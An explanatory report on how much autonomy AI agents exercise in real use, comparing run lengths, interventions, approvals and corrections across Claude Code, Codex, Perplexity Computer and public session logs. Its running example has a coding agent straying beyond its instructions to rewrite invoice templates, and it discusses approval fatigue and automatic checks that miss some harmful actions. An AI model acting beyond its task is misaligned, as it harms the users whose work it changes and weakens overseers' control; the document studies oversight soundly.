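# Measuring how much autonomy AI agents exercise in real use

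## What autonomy in use means and what can be counted

An AI agent is a software system that uses tools to act on a person's behalf. While a chatbot replies to a question with text, an agent can search the web, open files, run programs or send messages, then use the results to choose its next step until it finishes the task or gets stuck. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers, and businesses have since begun trying them in customer service, sales and finance. Chatbot exchanges tend to be short and self-contained, while agents, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), can operate independently for minutes or hours.

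Autonomy here means how far an agent works without human direction and oversight. A person who approves every step can catch a mistake before it does damage, while someone who checks an hour later may find the damage already done. Researchers can test in a laboratory how much an agent can do alone, but they need records of actual use to learn how much independence people give it.

### A coding agent at work

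Suppose a developer who maintains a small shop's website opens a coding agent in the folder that holds the site's code and gives it four instructions over an afternoon. She first asks which file sends the order confirmations, and the agent runs one search and answers after 30 seconds. She then asks why some customers get the email twice, and the agent reads two files and explains the fault in 45 seconds. When she tells it to fix the fault, it takes two minutes and six actions: it opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, edits the file again, reruns the tests and saves the change to the project's history. Finally, she asks it to move all the shop's email to a new provider. The agent works for 40 minutes and takes 91 actions before she notices it rewriting the invoice templates, which she wanted left alone, and stops it.

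Each search, edit or test run is a tool call, or action. A turn is everything the agent does from receiving an instruction until it stops, and the four turns together make a session. The software runs a loop within each turn. The language model receives the instruction and the conversation so far, and produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again.

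Names for these units vary. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a public record of about 4,300 sessions by 43 developers, calls a turn a "request" and one pass through the loop a "step". *Codified Context*, a 2026 account of one large software project, counts 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 "autonomous agent turns" over 283 sessions. Its "turn" is a much smaller unit than a turn as defined here, with about six to each human prompt, so comparing the two counts directly would give an error of roughly that factor.

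Measuring how long an agent runs also requires a rule for what time to count. The developer's session filled an afternoon, but the agent worked for only about 43 minutes of it. Long idle periods like this are normal. According to the website for the same dataset, SyFI's *TraceLab*, human idle time makes up about 90% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and about 94% with Codex, OpenAI's. Session length is therefore a poor measure of how long an agent runs. SyFI's *Trace Atlas* times each request from the user's message to the end of the agent's response, including the time that tools take to run but not the human idle time that follows. Anthropic stops timing when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

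### Capability, permission and use

People often fail to distinguish between what a model could do unaided, what a product allows it to do, and what it does for a particular user.

Researchers use tests to measure what an agent is capable of. The research organisation METR, for instance, estimates time horizons, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. What an agent is permitted to do depends on its settings. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, a 2026 paper on studying the traces that coding agents leave, describes how a user can allow every use of a tool, approve uses case by case, or forbid the tool. Operators can also limit the agent's loop. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, lists limits on time, tool calls, permissible side effects and tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Exercised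 autonomy is how independently the agent acts, within those limits, on a real task from a real person.

If the developer had switched on auto-approve, the agent would never have had to ask before acting, and its model and permissions would have stayed the same all afternoon. The difference between one action in the first turn and 91 in the last would then have come entirely from what she asked for and when she stepped in.

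Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as an "emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped jointly by the model's behaviour, the user's oversight and the product's design. For example, a model can pause to ask a question, a user can choose whether to monitor the agent closely, and a product can require approval by default, as Claude Code does. Anthropic does not formally define the term.

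In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. Developers can choose that extent separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

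These two views lead to different measurements. If autonomy is a design decision, an assessor can examine an agent before release and assign a value that holds until the developer changes the agent or its environment. If autonomy emerges from use, it varies from user to user even for the same agent, and the assessor needs logs to measure it. The shop example supports Anthropic's view as a description, since nobody redesigned anything between the first turn and the last. The design view is probably more useful to a regulator, who can limit what a developer builds but can hardly limit what users ask for.

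Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure autonomy, which they call assisted evaluation. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and the assessor checks whether its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a standby user (a person or another AI system) helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, and in later rounds by giving advice and more substantial help. The standby user logs every contribution. The result is the smallest amount of involvement with which the agent passes. An ordinary benchmark would fail both an agent that needed a single click of approval and one that needed constant rescue, but Feng and colleagues point out that the first may pose much the same risk as an agent that needs no approval.

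Each task may need several rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting from a guess at the answer to save some of them. A bigger limitation here is that the procedure takes place in a test. Nobody can rerun the developer's afternoon with a little less help each time to find out how much she needed to give. Measures of deployment therefore have to use the involvement that happened, whether or not it was needed.

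### Four families of measure

Most published figures on exercised autonomy fall into four types. The table gives the formula for each and its value in the shop session.

| Measure | Formula | Shop session |
|---|---|---|
| Run length | agent's working time ÷ turns, or tool calls ÷ turns | mean of 10.8 minutes, or 25 actions |
| Intervention rate | interventions ÷ sessions, ÷ turns, or ÷ actions | 1 per session, 25% of turns, 1% of actions |
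| Agent's share of decisions | decisions the agent made ÷ all decisions | depends on which decisions the analyst lists |
| Unassisted completion | tasks finished with no human intervention ÷ all tasks | 75% or 0%, depending on what counts as a task |

**Run length** is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread. Anthropic calls the duration of a turn an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A better model may finish the same work sooner, and subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts, can work in parallel. Both shorten turns without any human taking back control. Counting tool calls removes the effect of speed, but an agent that bundles three commands into one call will have a lower count than one that issues them separately. Interruptions distort both duration and tool-call counts. The developer's last turn lasted 40 minutes because she ended it then, so we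 know only that it would have lasted longer without the interruption.

**Intervention rates** depend heavily on the denominator. The developer interrupted one turn in four but one action in a hundred. The rate per action is less stable because it depends on how the agent divides up its work. Had the agent done the same work in the last turn with 30 larger commands, the session would have had 39 actions and the rate would have risen to 2.6%, with no change in her behaviour. The available data can also limit the choice of denominator. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own product, so it reports interventions per session and interruptions per turn. For agents that other companies build on its models, it has no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions, so it reports the share of individual tool calls with some human involvement.

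Analysts also have to decide what counts as an intervention. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. The figure rose to 50.2% when the researchers also counted pushback, meaning corrections, rejections and failure reports after a turn had ended. Counting approvals can raise the rate further. If the shop's developer had left auto-approve off and confirmed every action by hand, her intervention rate per action would have been close to 100%, even with the same agent doing the same work.

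Interventions and run length also affect each other. The *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers runs in which an agent prepares a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before accepting it. The first run set off by a human comment was shorter by 20.8 iterations and 8.4 minutes, presumably because fixing a detail is a smaller job than the original task. If so, small corrections lower the average run length even when the original run was as independent as any other.

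Interventions reflect only the oversight that people gave, so their rate can fall because an agent needs less oversight or because users have stopped looking. *Wink*, a 2026 paper on a system that steers misbehaving coding agents back on course, describes engineer interventions per session as a direct measure of the human oversight required. In a live trial that compared users with and without the system, interventions per session fell by 4.2%. The trial compared two groups over the same period, so it is fairly reasonable to infer that the agents needed less oversight, particularly as failed tool calls fell too. The inference is much weaker for a trend over time in one product, because users may have stopped looking in the meantime.

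**The agent's share of decisions** is closer to what most people mean by autonomy, but measuring it takes far more interpretation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier (a model that sorts or scores text) lists the meaningful decisions in each session and attributes each one to the user or the agent. It separates planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

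Counting planning and execution decisions separately is wise because a combined share would depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. Suppose it finds four planning decisions in the shop session, one made by the agent, and six execution decisions, five made by the agent. The agent's combined share is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If the classifier splits every execution decision in two, the share rises to 11 out of 16, or 69%, though the session is the same. Neither count gives extra weight to the agent's choice to touch the invoices, which was the decision that mattered most.

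Measuring **unassisted completion** requires defining what a task is and when it is finished. The agent completed three out of four tasks without intervention if each instruction counts as a task, but none if the whole afternoon's work of getting the shop's email into order counts as one. The measure suits work that is already divided into separate tasks, such as calls to a help desk, and customer-service companies have long reported versions of it.

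### Medians, means and extreme percentiles

Run lengths are very lopsided, so the median and mean can differ widely. The developer's four turns lasted 30, 45, 120 and 2,400 seconds. The median is halfway between the two middle values, or 82.5 seconds. The mean is the total divided by the number of turns, 2,595 ÷ 4, or about 10.8 minutes, though no turn was close to that length. For actions, the median is 4 and the mean is 25.

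The median describes the typical instruction. For someone who cares about the agent's working time, perhaps because errors build up while nobody is watching, the distribution of that time across turns is more useful. The last turn accounts for 92% of the time and 91 of the 100 actions.

Real logs are skewed in the same way. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the mean request involved 10.8 tool calls and the median request only two. At least a quarter of requests involved none, one in ten involved 30 or more, and one in a hundred involved 113 or more. Zhu and colleagues describe the loop as mostly autonomous because tool results trigger most steps and user messages trigger few. That is true of steps, but the agent can still do very little in a typical request.

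Analysts use extreme percentiles to study long runs. The 99.9th percentile is the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds. Anthropic tracks this figure for Claude Code, where it passed 45 minutes in early January 2026 while the median turn lasted around 45 seconds. A handful of turns is too few to estimate this percentile, and even in a log of a million turns it depends on the longest thousand, which may come from an unusual set of users.

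Extreme percentiles also move when the mix of users changes. Suppose ten turns in a log of 1,000 last longer than 40 minutes, so the 99th percentile is 40 minutes. If new users then add 1,000 short turns, only 0.5% of turns exceed 40 minutes and the 99th percentile drops, possibly by a lot, even though existing users behave as before. Anthropic gives rapid growth in its user base as one possible reason its own figure fell after mid-January.

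### Where the evidence comes from

Companies that make agents hold telemetry, which a product logs automatically as people use it, and some publish statistics from it. Researchers gather session logs that developers have made public; *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 such sessions. AI companies also run classifiers over private conversations to sort them by type of use. Customer-service departments record which contacts reached a human employee, public code repositories preserve the changes agents proposed and people's comments on them, and network operators can see some of agents' web traffic. Surveys and spending records cover organisations that publish no logs. Benchmarks measure what agents are capable of, for comparison with what they do in use. Outside software, instrumented cars provide a parallel by logging each time a driver takes back control. Of these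 sources, only vendor telemetry times every turn across a product's whole user base, and outsiders see only what the vendor releases.

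## How long agents run and how much they do per instruction

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish statistics on how long their coding agents run, based on records the agents send back. Anthropic timed single turns in Claude Code, while OpenAI added up the running time of all the Codex work that one person starts in a day. Anthropic has also counted the actions that follow each instruction.

### What the clock includes

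Anthropic measures a turn from its start until the agent stops, which includes time spent waiting for tools. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, tools accounted for about 60% of the time between an instruction and the agent's last output. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of the tool time. One turn may therefore last far longer than another simply because it ran a slow test suite.

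Some of the waiting is for the user, because an agent that needs permission for an action cannot continue until the user responds. The definition in Anthropic's post does not specify whether this time counts. For most Codex tool calls, Zhu and colleagues could compare the time from call to result with the time the tool was running. Of the 418 hours between call and result, 78 (about 19%) fell outside the tools' running time. The researchers suspect that approvals explain the longest of these delays.

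Subagents have the opposite effect. If three work in parallel for ten minutes, the turn lasts about ten minutes even though they did 30 minutes of work in total.

Anthropic's turn durations cover only interactive sessions, in which a person converses with the agent, and OpenAI excludes turns that run as part of a batch script. Developers can also launch Claude Code from a script with a single prompt or build it into an automated pipeline. In its June 2026 study, Anthropic calls this non-interactive use "a substantial share of activity". The published run lengths therefore miss many of the agents that work with the least human involvement.

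### Claude Code's longest turns

Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on two sources: Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which thousands of customers build agents on its models. Anthropic could time whole turns only in Claude Code. It could not link the API calls into sessions, so it had Claude score each call for autonomy from 1 to 10. Calls that automatically sent out meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and calls that moved reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9. Anthropic regards the scores as useful for comparing actions but does not read much into any single value. Agents that make many calls also weigh more heavily in the API sample.

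The median length of a Claude Code turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic's headline for this finding, that Claude Code "is working autonomously for longer", is true of the longest turns but not of the typical one.

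The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have caused a jump at each launch. It suggests instead that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself improved. This would mean people were already using less autonomy than the existing models could handle.

This argument counts against an immediate increase in turn length after each release, but much less against a delayed one. People need time to switch to a new model and learn what it can do. A new model may also finish old tasks sooner while users start giving it harder ones, and these effects would partly cancel. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code telemetry by a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, plots each model separately. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.7 started out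 lower, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, and settled near 90 minutes. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes. Jellyfish Research concludes that new models increase how long agents run, but in these numbers the increase looks mostly temporary. The change took weeks, and a curve that pools all models could easily blur it.

To explain the decline, Anthropic points first to the doubling of its user base between January and mid-February. A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. If the new users doubled the number of turns but added no long ones, the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds would fall to the length that one in 500 exceeded before. Anthropic's post does not give the full distribution, but in the Jellyfish data the 99th percentile is 27 minutes and the 99.9th is 94, and interpolating between them puts the one-in-500 length about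 31% below the one-in-1,000 length. The same percentage drop in Claude Code would cut 45 minutes to about 31. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic puts the figure at about 42 minutes, so even a much weaker version of this effect would explain the drop. The same reasoning suggests that, if new users were also diluting the figure in the autumn, established users' turns lengthened faster then than the chart indicates.

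Anthropic also suggests that people returned from hobby projects over the holidays to more tightly defined work tasks. If so, hobby projects probably also inflated the early January peak, and part of the rise was seasonal. Holiday projects cannot explain the increase in October and November.

Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, describes the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out. A rebound would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, because an influx of new users should push the figure down and the company said there was no jump at model releases. But Anthropic's post appeared on 18 February, so the chart contains very little use of Opus 4.6. The best way to settle the matter would be to track turn length for the same accounts over time. Anthropic's post breaks down approvals and interruptions by users' experience, but not turn length.

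Later datasets have longer tails:

| Source | Median | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: all interactive Claude Code use, early January 2026 | about 45 seconds | – | over 45 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research: customers' Claude Code use, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues: 43 developers' Claude Code and Codex use, to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 44 minutes | – |

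The table does not show growth from 45 to 94 minutes. Jellyfish Research counts in whole minutes, includes idle gaps and adds one minute to every turn, so its median of one minute is the lowest value its formula can produce. It describes its turns as interactive, but it notes that its telemetry doesn't record how a user launched the agent, so the data may include scripted runs. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' data mostly build and test research software, and about 1 in 100 of their turns lasts as long as 1 in 1,000 did in Anthropic's data. I suspect that who was measured explains more of the gap than the date does.

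### Actions per instruction

Anthropic's June study also counted actions per prompt in its roughly 400,000 sessions. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and about 2,400 words of output. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and roughly one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

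The number of actions Claude took per turn depended on who made the decisions. It took about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

How much an agent does per instruction also depends on how well the user understands the task. Anthropic had Claude use each transcript to rate the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who tended to correct whom. Expertise is specific to the task, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. In typical novice sessions, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

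Much of this gap between novices and experts seems to reflect differences in the work. In an Anthropic regression that controlled for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.41 times as many actions, compared with 2.4 times as many in the raw figures. The remaining effect is statistically significant and appears in every kind of work. It isn't clear how much of it expertise causes, because the expertise rating and the action count come from the same transcript. A session might be rated more expert because Claude did a lot in response to one instruction.

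A typical instruction can lead to far fewer actions than the average of 10. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the mean was also close to 10, but the median was only two. Many turns involve no action at all. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by OpenAI staff, reports that only about 60% of Codex turns used any external tool in one week of June 2026.

Instructions are also hard to count because the software around a model can send it messages that look as if they came from the user, such as reminders or a scheduled signal to wake up and check for work. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behaviour from real sessions, separated these from messages that people wrote. Users wrote 74.8% of the inputs in Claude Code sessions but just 30.8% in sessions with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The average OpenClaw session had 22.2 tool calls.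 Dividing by all 10.7 inputs gives about two calls per instruction, while dividing by the 3.3 that a person wrote gives nearly seven. For Claude Code the equivalent figures are 6.7 and 9.0. The choice of which inputs to count will matter much more for agents that wake themselves up than for a coding agent that mostly responds to its user.

### Adding up a day of Codex

Johnston and colleagues measured how much agent work a person starts in a day. On 11 June 2026, Codex ran for 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee who used it. At the 99th percentile, it ran for about 71 hours on an average recent day.

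A day can contain 71 hours because the researchers add up overlapping turns. Three agents working from nine until noon count as nine hours, so 71 hours equals about three agents running around the clock, or nine running through an eight-hour working day. The total is a poor guide to the length of any single run. A turn also counts in full towards the day it starts, even if it continues overnight. OpenAI's own summary of the paper gives a more cautious figure, "more than 60 hours", for the same group in June.

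Within a turn, Johnston and colleagues count gaps of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses as running time. They remove longer gaps, which they attribute mostly to agents that are paused or waiting for the user. Some cut-off is necessary, but any cut-off makes errors in both directions. This one excludes a silent 45-minute build, though the agent was working, and includes 20 minutes spent waiting for the user to answer a permission request.

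In SyFI's data, about 70% of the waits for a Codex user's next message ended within five minutes and about 95% within an hour, so a 30-minute rule would let most waits through. The short waits make up almost none of the total waiting time, however, so the rule should still remove most of the idle hours. These are waits between turns, and people may respond to a permission request faster or slower than they write a new instruction. I expect the inflation from the remaining waits to be modest for people who use one agent, and possibly larger for those who run many and leave some of them waiting.

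The researchers measured concurrency as the highest number of turns each user had running at once during a week, counting turns in different threads that overlapped for more than 30 seconds. About 67% of users on organisational accounts and 64% on individual accounts never had two at once, and most of the others peaked at two. Within OpenAI, only 10.7% never ran more than one agent at once, and 28.6% peaked at five or more. Because a single 31-second overlap in a week counts as running agents in parallel, the share of people who routinely do so is probably lower in all three groups than these figures suggest.

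Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, because its employees have no usage limits, know the models well and receive training in Codex. Outside the company, the median user runs Codex only intermittently, though running time at the 99th percentile grew by roughly 25% on organisational accounts and 50% on individual ones over the period studied. The Next Web, a technology news site, notes that every statistic in the paper comes from OpenAI, which has a financial incentive to promote the product. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis with another cut-off.

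Anthropic's June study gives a loosely comparable figure for its own product, Claude Code, which users have running for an average of 20 hours a week, or almost three hours a day. This is a mean, so the typical user probably has it running for less.

### The same task in two products

None of these datasets can separate the effect of the product from the effect of the task, because people bring different work to different tools. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells both Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out tasks. To avoid this problem, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares sessions in which the same user gave both products a near-identical request. Computer worked for 26 minutes per session on average, compared with 33 seconds for Search.

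Yang, in an essay also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, reports that the sample had 10,000 matched pairs and that the gap was about 40-fold at the median and 48-fold at the mean. Computer paused to ask the user something in 38% of sessions, most often for approval, and Search did so in 0.8%. Yet users stopped the two products about equally often, in 3.7% of Computer sessions and 3.4% of Search sessions. Yang takes this as a sign that people largely trust Computer to finish once they have launched it. Users may also have been doing something else during a 26-minute run and so not been there to stop it.

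This is the clearest evidence available that product design affects run length, since the user and the opening request are the same in both products. It has limits, some of which Yang acknowledges. The users were early adopters in the first three months after Computer's launch, and the method only covers requests that someone also put to a search tool. The work after the first message may also differ. Perplexity has an interest in its agent comparing well with its older product.

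The paper's other main finding is an estimate that Computer cut completion time from 269 minutes to 36. The researchers calculated the 269 minutes by assigning each of Computer's actions the time an experienced person would need for it, rather than by timing people doing the work. The 36 minutes combine 26 minutes of observed machine work with an assumed 10 minutes of human oversight. Because the 26 minutes were observed, they are the part of the comparison to rely on for measuring autonomy.

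### What makes a run long

A faster model could shorten a turn even if the agent did the same work. If the shop developer's 40-minute turn divided as in Zhu and colleagues' logs, the model spent about 16 minutes generating text and tools ran for the other 24. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6, which generates output 2.5 times faster, would cut the 16 minutes to 6.4 and the whole turn to about 30. The agent would have taken the same 91 actions with the same lack of supervision, but its run length would have fallen by about a quarter.

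Harder tasks make runs longer, and so do stalls. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had been going for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish, and another that was running a scheduled check every 10 minutes without producing anything. This is a problem for Anthropic's view that the longest turns are the most informative about the most ambitious uses. Some of them surely do reflect ambitious work, but others are hung processes or slow builds, and a percentile doesn't separate the two.

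In the Jellyfish data, turns above the 99.9th percentile in length averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of code changes), about 20 times the 0.020 averaged by turns below the 90th percentile. But the long turns lasted at least 94 minutes. If the average short turn takes two minutes, the long ones produce less than half as many commits per minute.

Jellyfish Research also reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, against 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. Much of this difference comes from defining supervision as the share of a turn's time in which the human is active. The same minute of typing takes up half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute turn.

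Run length and action count don't measure the quality of the work. In its longest turn, the shop agent started rewriting invoice templates that it should have left alone, and every edit added to both figures. Jellyfish Research found that long turns with little supervision added about 11,800 net lines of code on average, 11 times as many as long turns with a lot of supervision, but it acknowledges that low supervision may also go with agents that drift off course. Perplexity's comparison does include a measure of quality, the sentiment of the user's next message. By that measure, dissatisfaction per query was 55% lower with Computer than with Search. This only captures problems that users noticed and complained about straight away, and someone who has just received the result of 26 minutes of work that they didn't watch may not have found its problems yet.

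## Approvals, interruptions, corrections and discarded work

A person can refuse an agent's action before it happens, interrupt the agent during a turn, push back after the turn ends, or discard the work later. These interventions appear in different records, and each published dataset covers only some of them.

| When the person steps in | What she does | Where it appears | What the record misses |
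|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | approves or refuses it | permission settings and prompts in telemetry | whether she read the request |
| During a turn | interrupts the agent | session logs | her reason, unless she gives one |
| After a turn | corrects, rejects or reports a failure | the text of her next message | problems she fixes without comment |
| After the work | undoes, deletes or rewrites it | file snapshots and version control | why she discarded it |

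In the shop example, the developer interrupted the agent while it was rewriting the invoice templates. If she then restored the old templates by hand without mentioning it, the session log would record only the interruption, and only a comparison of the files would show that she had also undone the agent's changes.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share grew to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

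Anthropic attributes the rising interruption rate to a change in how people supervise agents as they gain experience. New users who approve every action can reject a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to stop the agent mid-turn. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the rising rate suggests that experienced users are still watching the agent.

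The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic plots the auto-approval and interruption rates separately. The people who auto-approve everything may also be the ones who interrupt. But the interruptions could equally come from experienced users who still approve actions by hand, while those on auto-approve have stopped watching. The interruption rate within auto-approved sessions would show which is true, but Anthropic's post does not include it.

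Some of the rise in auto-approve may also come from users who don't auto-approve being less likely to reach high session counts. Anthropic's curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the post appeared 152 days later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 quit or use the product too little to reach 750 sessions, auto-approvers make up 20 of the remaining 50, so their share doubles to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. I expect that users also learn to trust the tool, but we can't tell from the curve how much of the rise is learning.

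Anthropic itself raises two other possibilities. Everyone starts with manual approval, so part of the shift may just be people setting up the product the way they always wanted it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* offers some indirect support for this from a study of developers at 500 companies that use Cursor, an AI code editor. It reports that better models led developers to attempt work that had been out of reach, though that is an effect of the model's ability, not the user's experience. Longer turns would also give users more time to interrupt, so a higher interruption rate per turn need not mean a higher rate per minute of work.

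Many interruptions are not corrections. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 14%, the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5%, the requirements had changed. The remaining interruptions, about a third, had other causes.

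Anthropic also used 500,000 completed turns to study why Claude stops of its own accord. Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), then to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for credentials or access (12%) and seek approval before an action (11%). A stop for a missing password is weak evidence about the agent's judgement, since it could not have continued anyway.

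From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These interventions must include much more than interruptions. If people interrupted 9% of turns, a session would need 60 turns to reach 5.4 interruptions, and Anthropic's June study found only about four prompts in a typical session. The fall therefore doesn't contradict the rise in interruptions among outside users.

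If the agent was getting better, we'd expect fewer interventions and more success. But Claude judged from each session whether the task had succeeded, and a session in which nobody noticed the mistakes can look a lot like one without any. Inattentive users could therefore both lower the intervention count and raise the measured success rate. The success rate also covers only the hardest category of task, while the intervention figure is an average per session. I still think improvement is the more likely explanation, because undetected errors seem unlikely to account for a doubling of the success rate.

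Approvals are even harder to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article on security, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. That could mean people click without reading, but a reviewer who reads everything would also approve about 93% if the agent proposed a bad action about one time in 15. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, which relies on automatic checks instead of frequent approval requests, though he notes that it would have let through 11% of the harmful actions in one evaluation. If such modes spread, the share of actions that a human approves will fall even if users trust the agent no more than before.

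### Corrections in public session logs

Telemetry can count approvals and interruptions, but counting pushback requires reading what users write. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford can do this with the SWE-chat dataset because the developers whose sessions it contains chose to publish them. These developers use Entire.io, an open-source tool that saves each session's transcript to a separate branch of the project's repository and links it to the resulting commits. The tool also records which committed lines came from the agent and which from the human. The researchers search GitHub for public repositories with these records and remove personal information and passwords before releasing the data.

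These developers are early adopters who work publicly, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The dataset also excludes sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's output, because those sessions have no commit to attach the transcript to.

In the September 2026 release, users of Claude Code interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%. The interruption rate is close to what Anthropic found among new users. Pushback was about ten times as common as interruption, which suggests that users mostly correct the agent after it has finished and they can see what it did.

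A language model sorted the user's messages into corrections, rejections, failure reports and everything else. Two human annotators agreed on whether a message was pushback in 85 of 90 cases, but the model matched the agreed human labels in only 79 of 100. Baumann and colleagues chose it over a model that matched 83 because it was much cheaper to run on full transcripts. The measured pushback rate was 46%, but the true rate would be about 25% if all 21 errors were false alarms and about 67% if all were misses. The errors probably cancel to some extent, so the true rate is likely closer to 46% than to either extreme.

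The definition of a correction is also broad enough to include a user changing the requirements mid-task, which need not mean that the agent did anything wrong. The correction rate depends on the type of work, and reached 74% for prompts about user interfaces, where people can quickly see that something looks off.

Interruptions can be ambiguous as well. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent presents a plan before it changes any code. The step that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all tool calls in SWE-chat but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. A user who stops the agent there is refusing to approve a plan, so counting this as an interruption confuses approval with interruption, two of the four points at which people can step in.

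SWE-chat has changed a lot since its first release in April 2026. The earlier interruption and pushback rates below come from that release, as reported in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study that reused the data.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | about 6,000 | almost 18,000 |
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions from Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% | 4.5% |
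| Turns followed by pushback | 41% | 45.7% |
| Agent-written code that reached commits | 44% | 59.4% |

The difference between releases in this table probably comes from the new repositories and users, not from users becoming more critical over time. Baumann and colleagues found that interruption and pushback rates stayed relatively stable from January to September within the current release.

The rise in the share of agent code that reached commits is larger and harder to explain. The wider mix of agents can't account for all of it. If Claude Code's share had stayed at 44%, the other agents would have needed a share of about 93% to bring the total to 59.4%, on a rough calculation that weights them by sessions. People also handed over more of the work. Sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, rose from under 20% in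 February to over 50% in recent months. Users keep more of the agent's code in those sessions, but only about nine percentage points more than in sessions where both wrote code, so this explains a small part of the 15-point rise. Better agents, easier projects or less picky users could explain the rest.

### How often Claude Code asks for clarification

Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic concludes that the agent limits its own autonomy when it is unsure. In SWE-chat, by contrast, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted 4.5%. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising and argue that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance.

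The two teams seem to have counted different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarification is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that gives the user a structured set of options. The dataset contains 8,601 of these calls and more than 229,000 prompts, or about one call for every 27 prompts, which fits a rate of about 3% of turns. An agent can also end its turn with a question in ordinary text, such as whether to keep the old email provider as a backup, without calling the tool. Anthropic had Claude read the context of each stop and group the reasons, so its count could include such questions, along with requests for credentials and test results.

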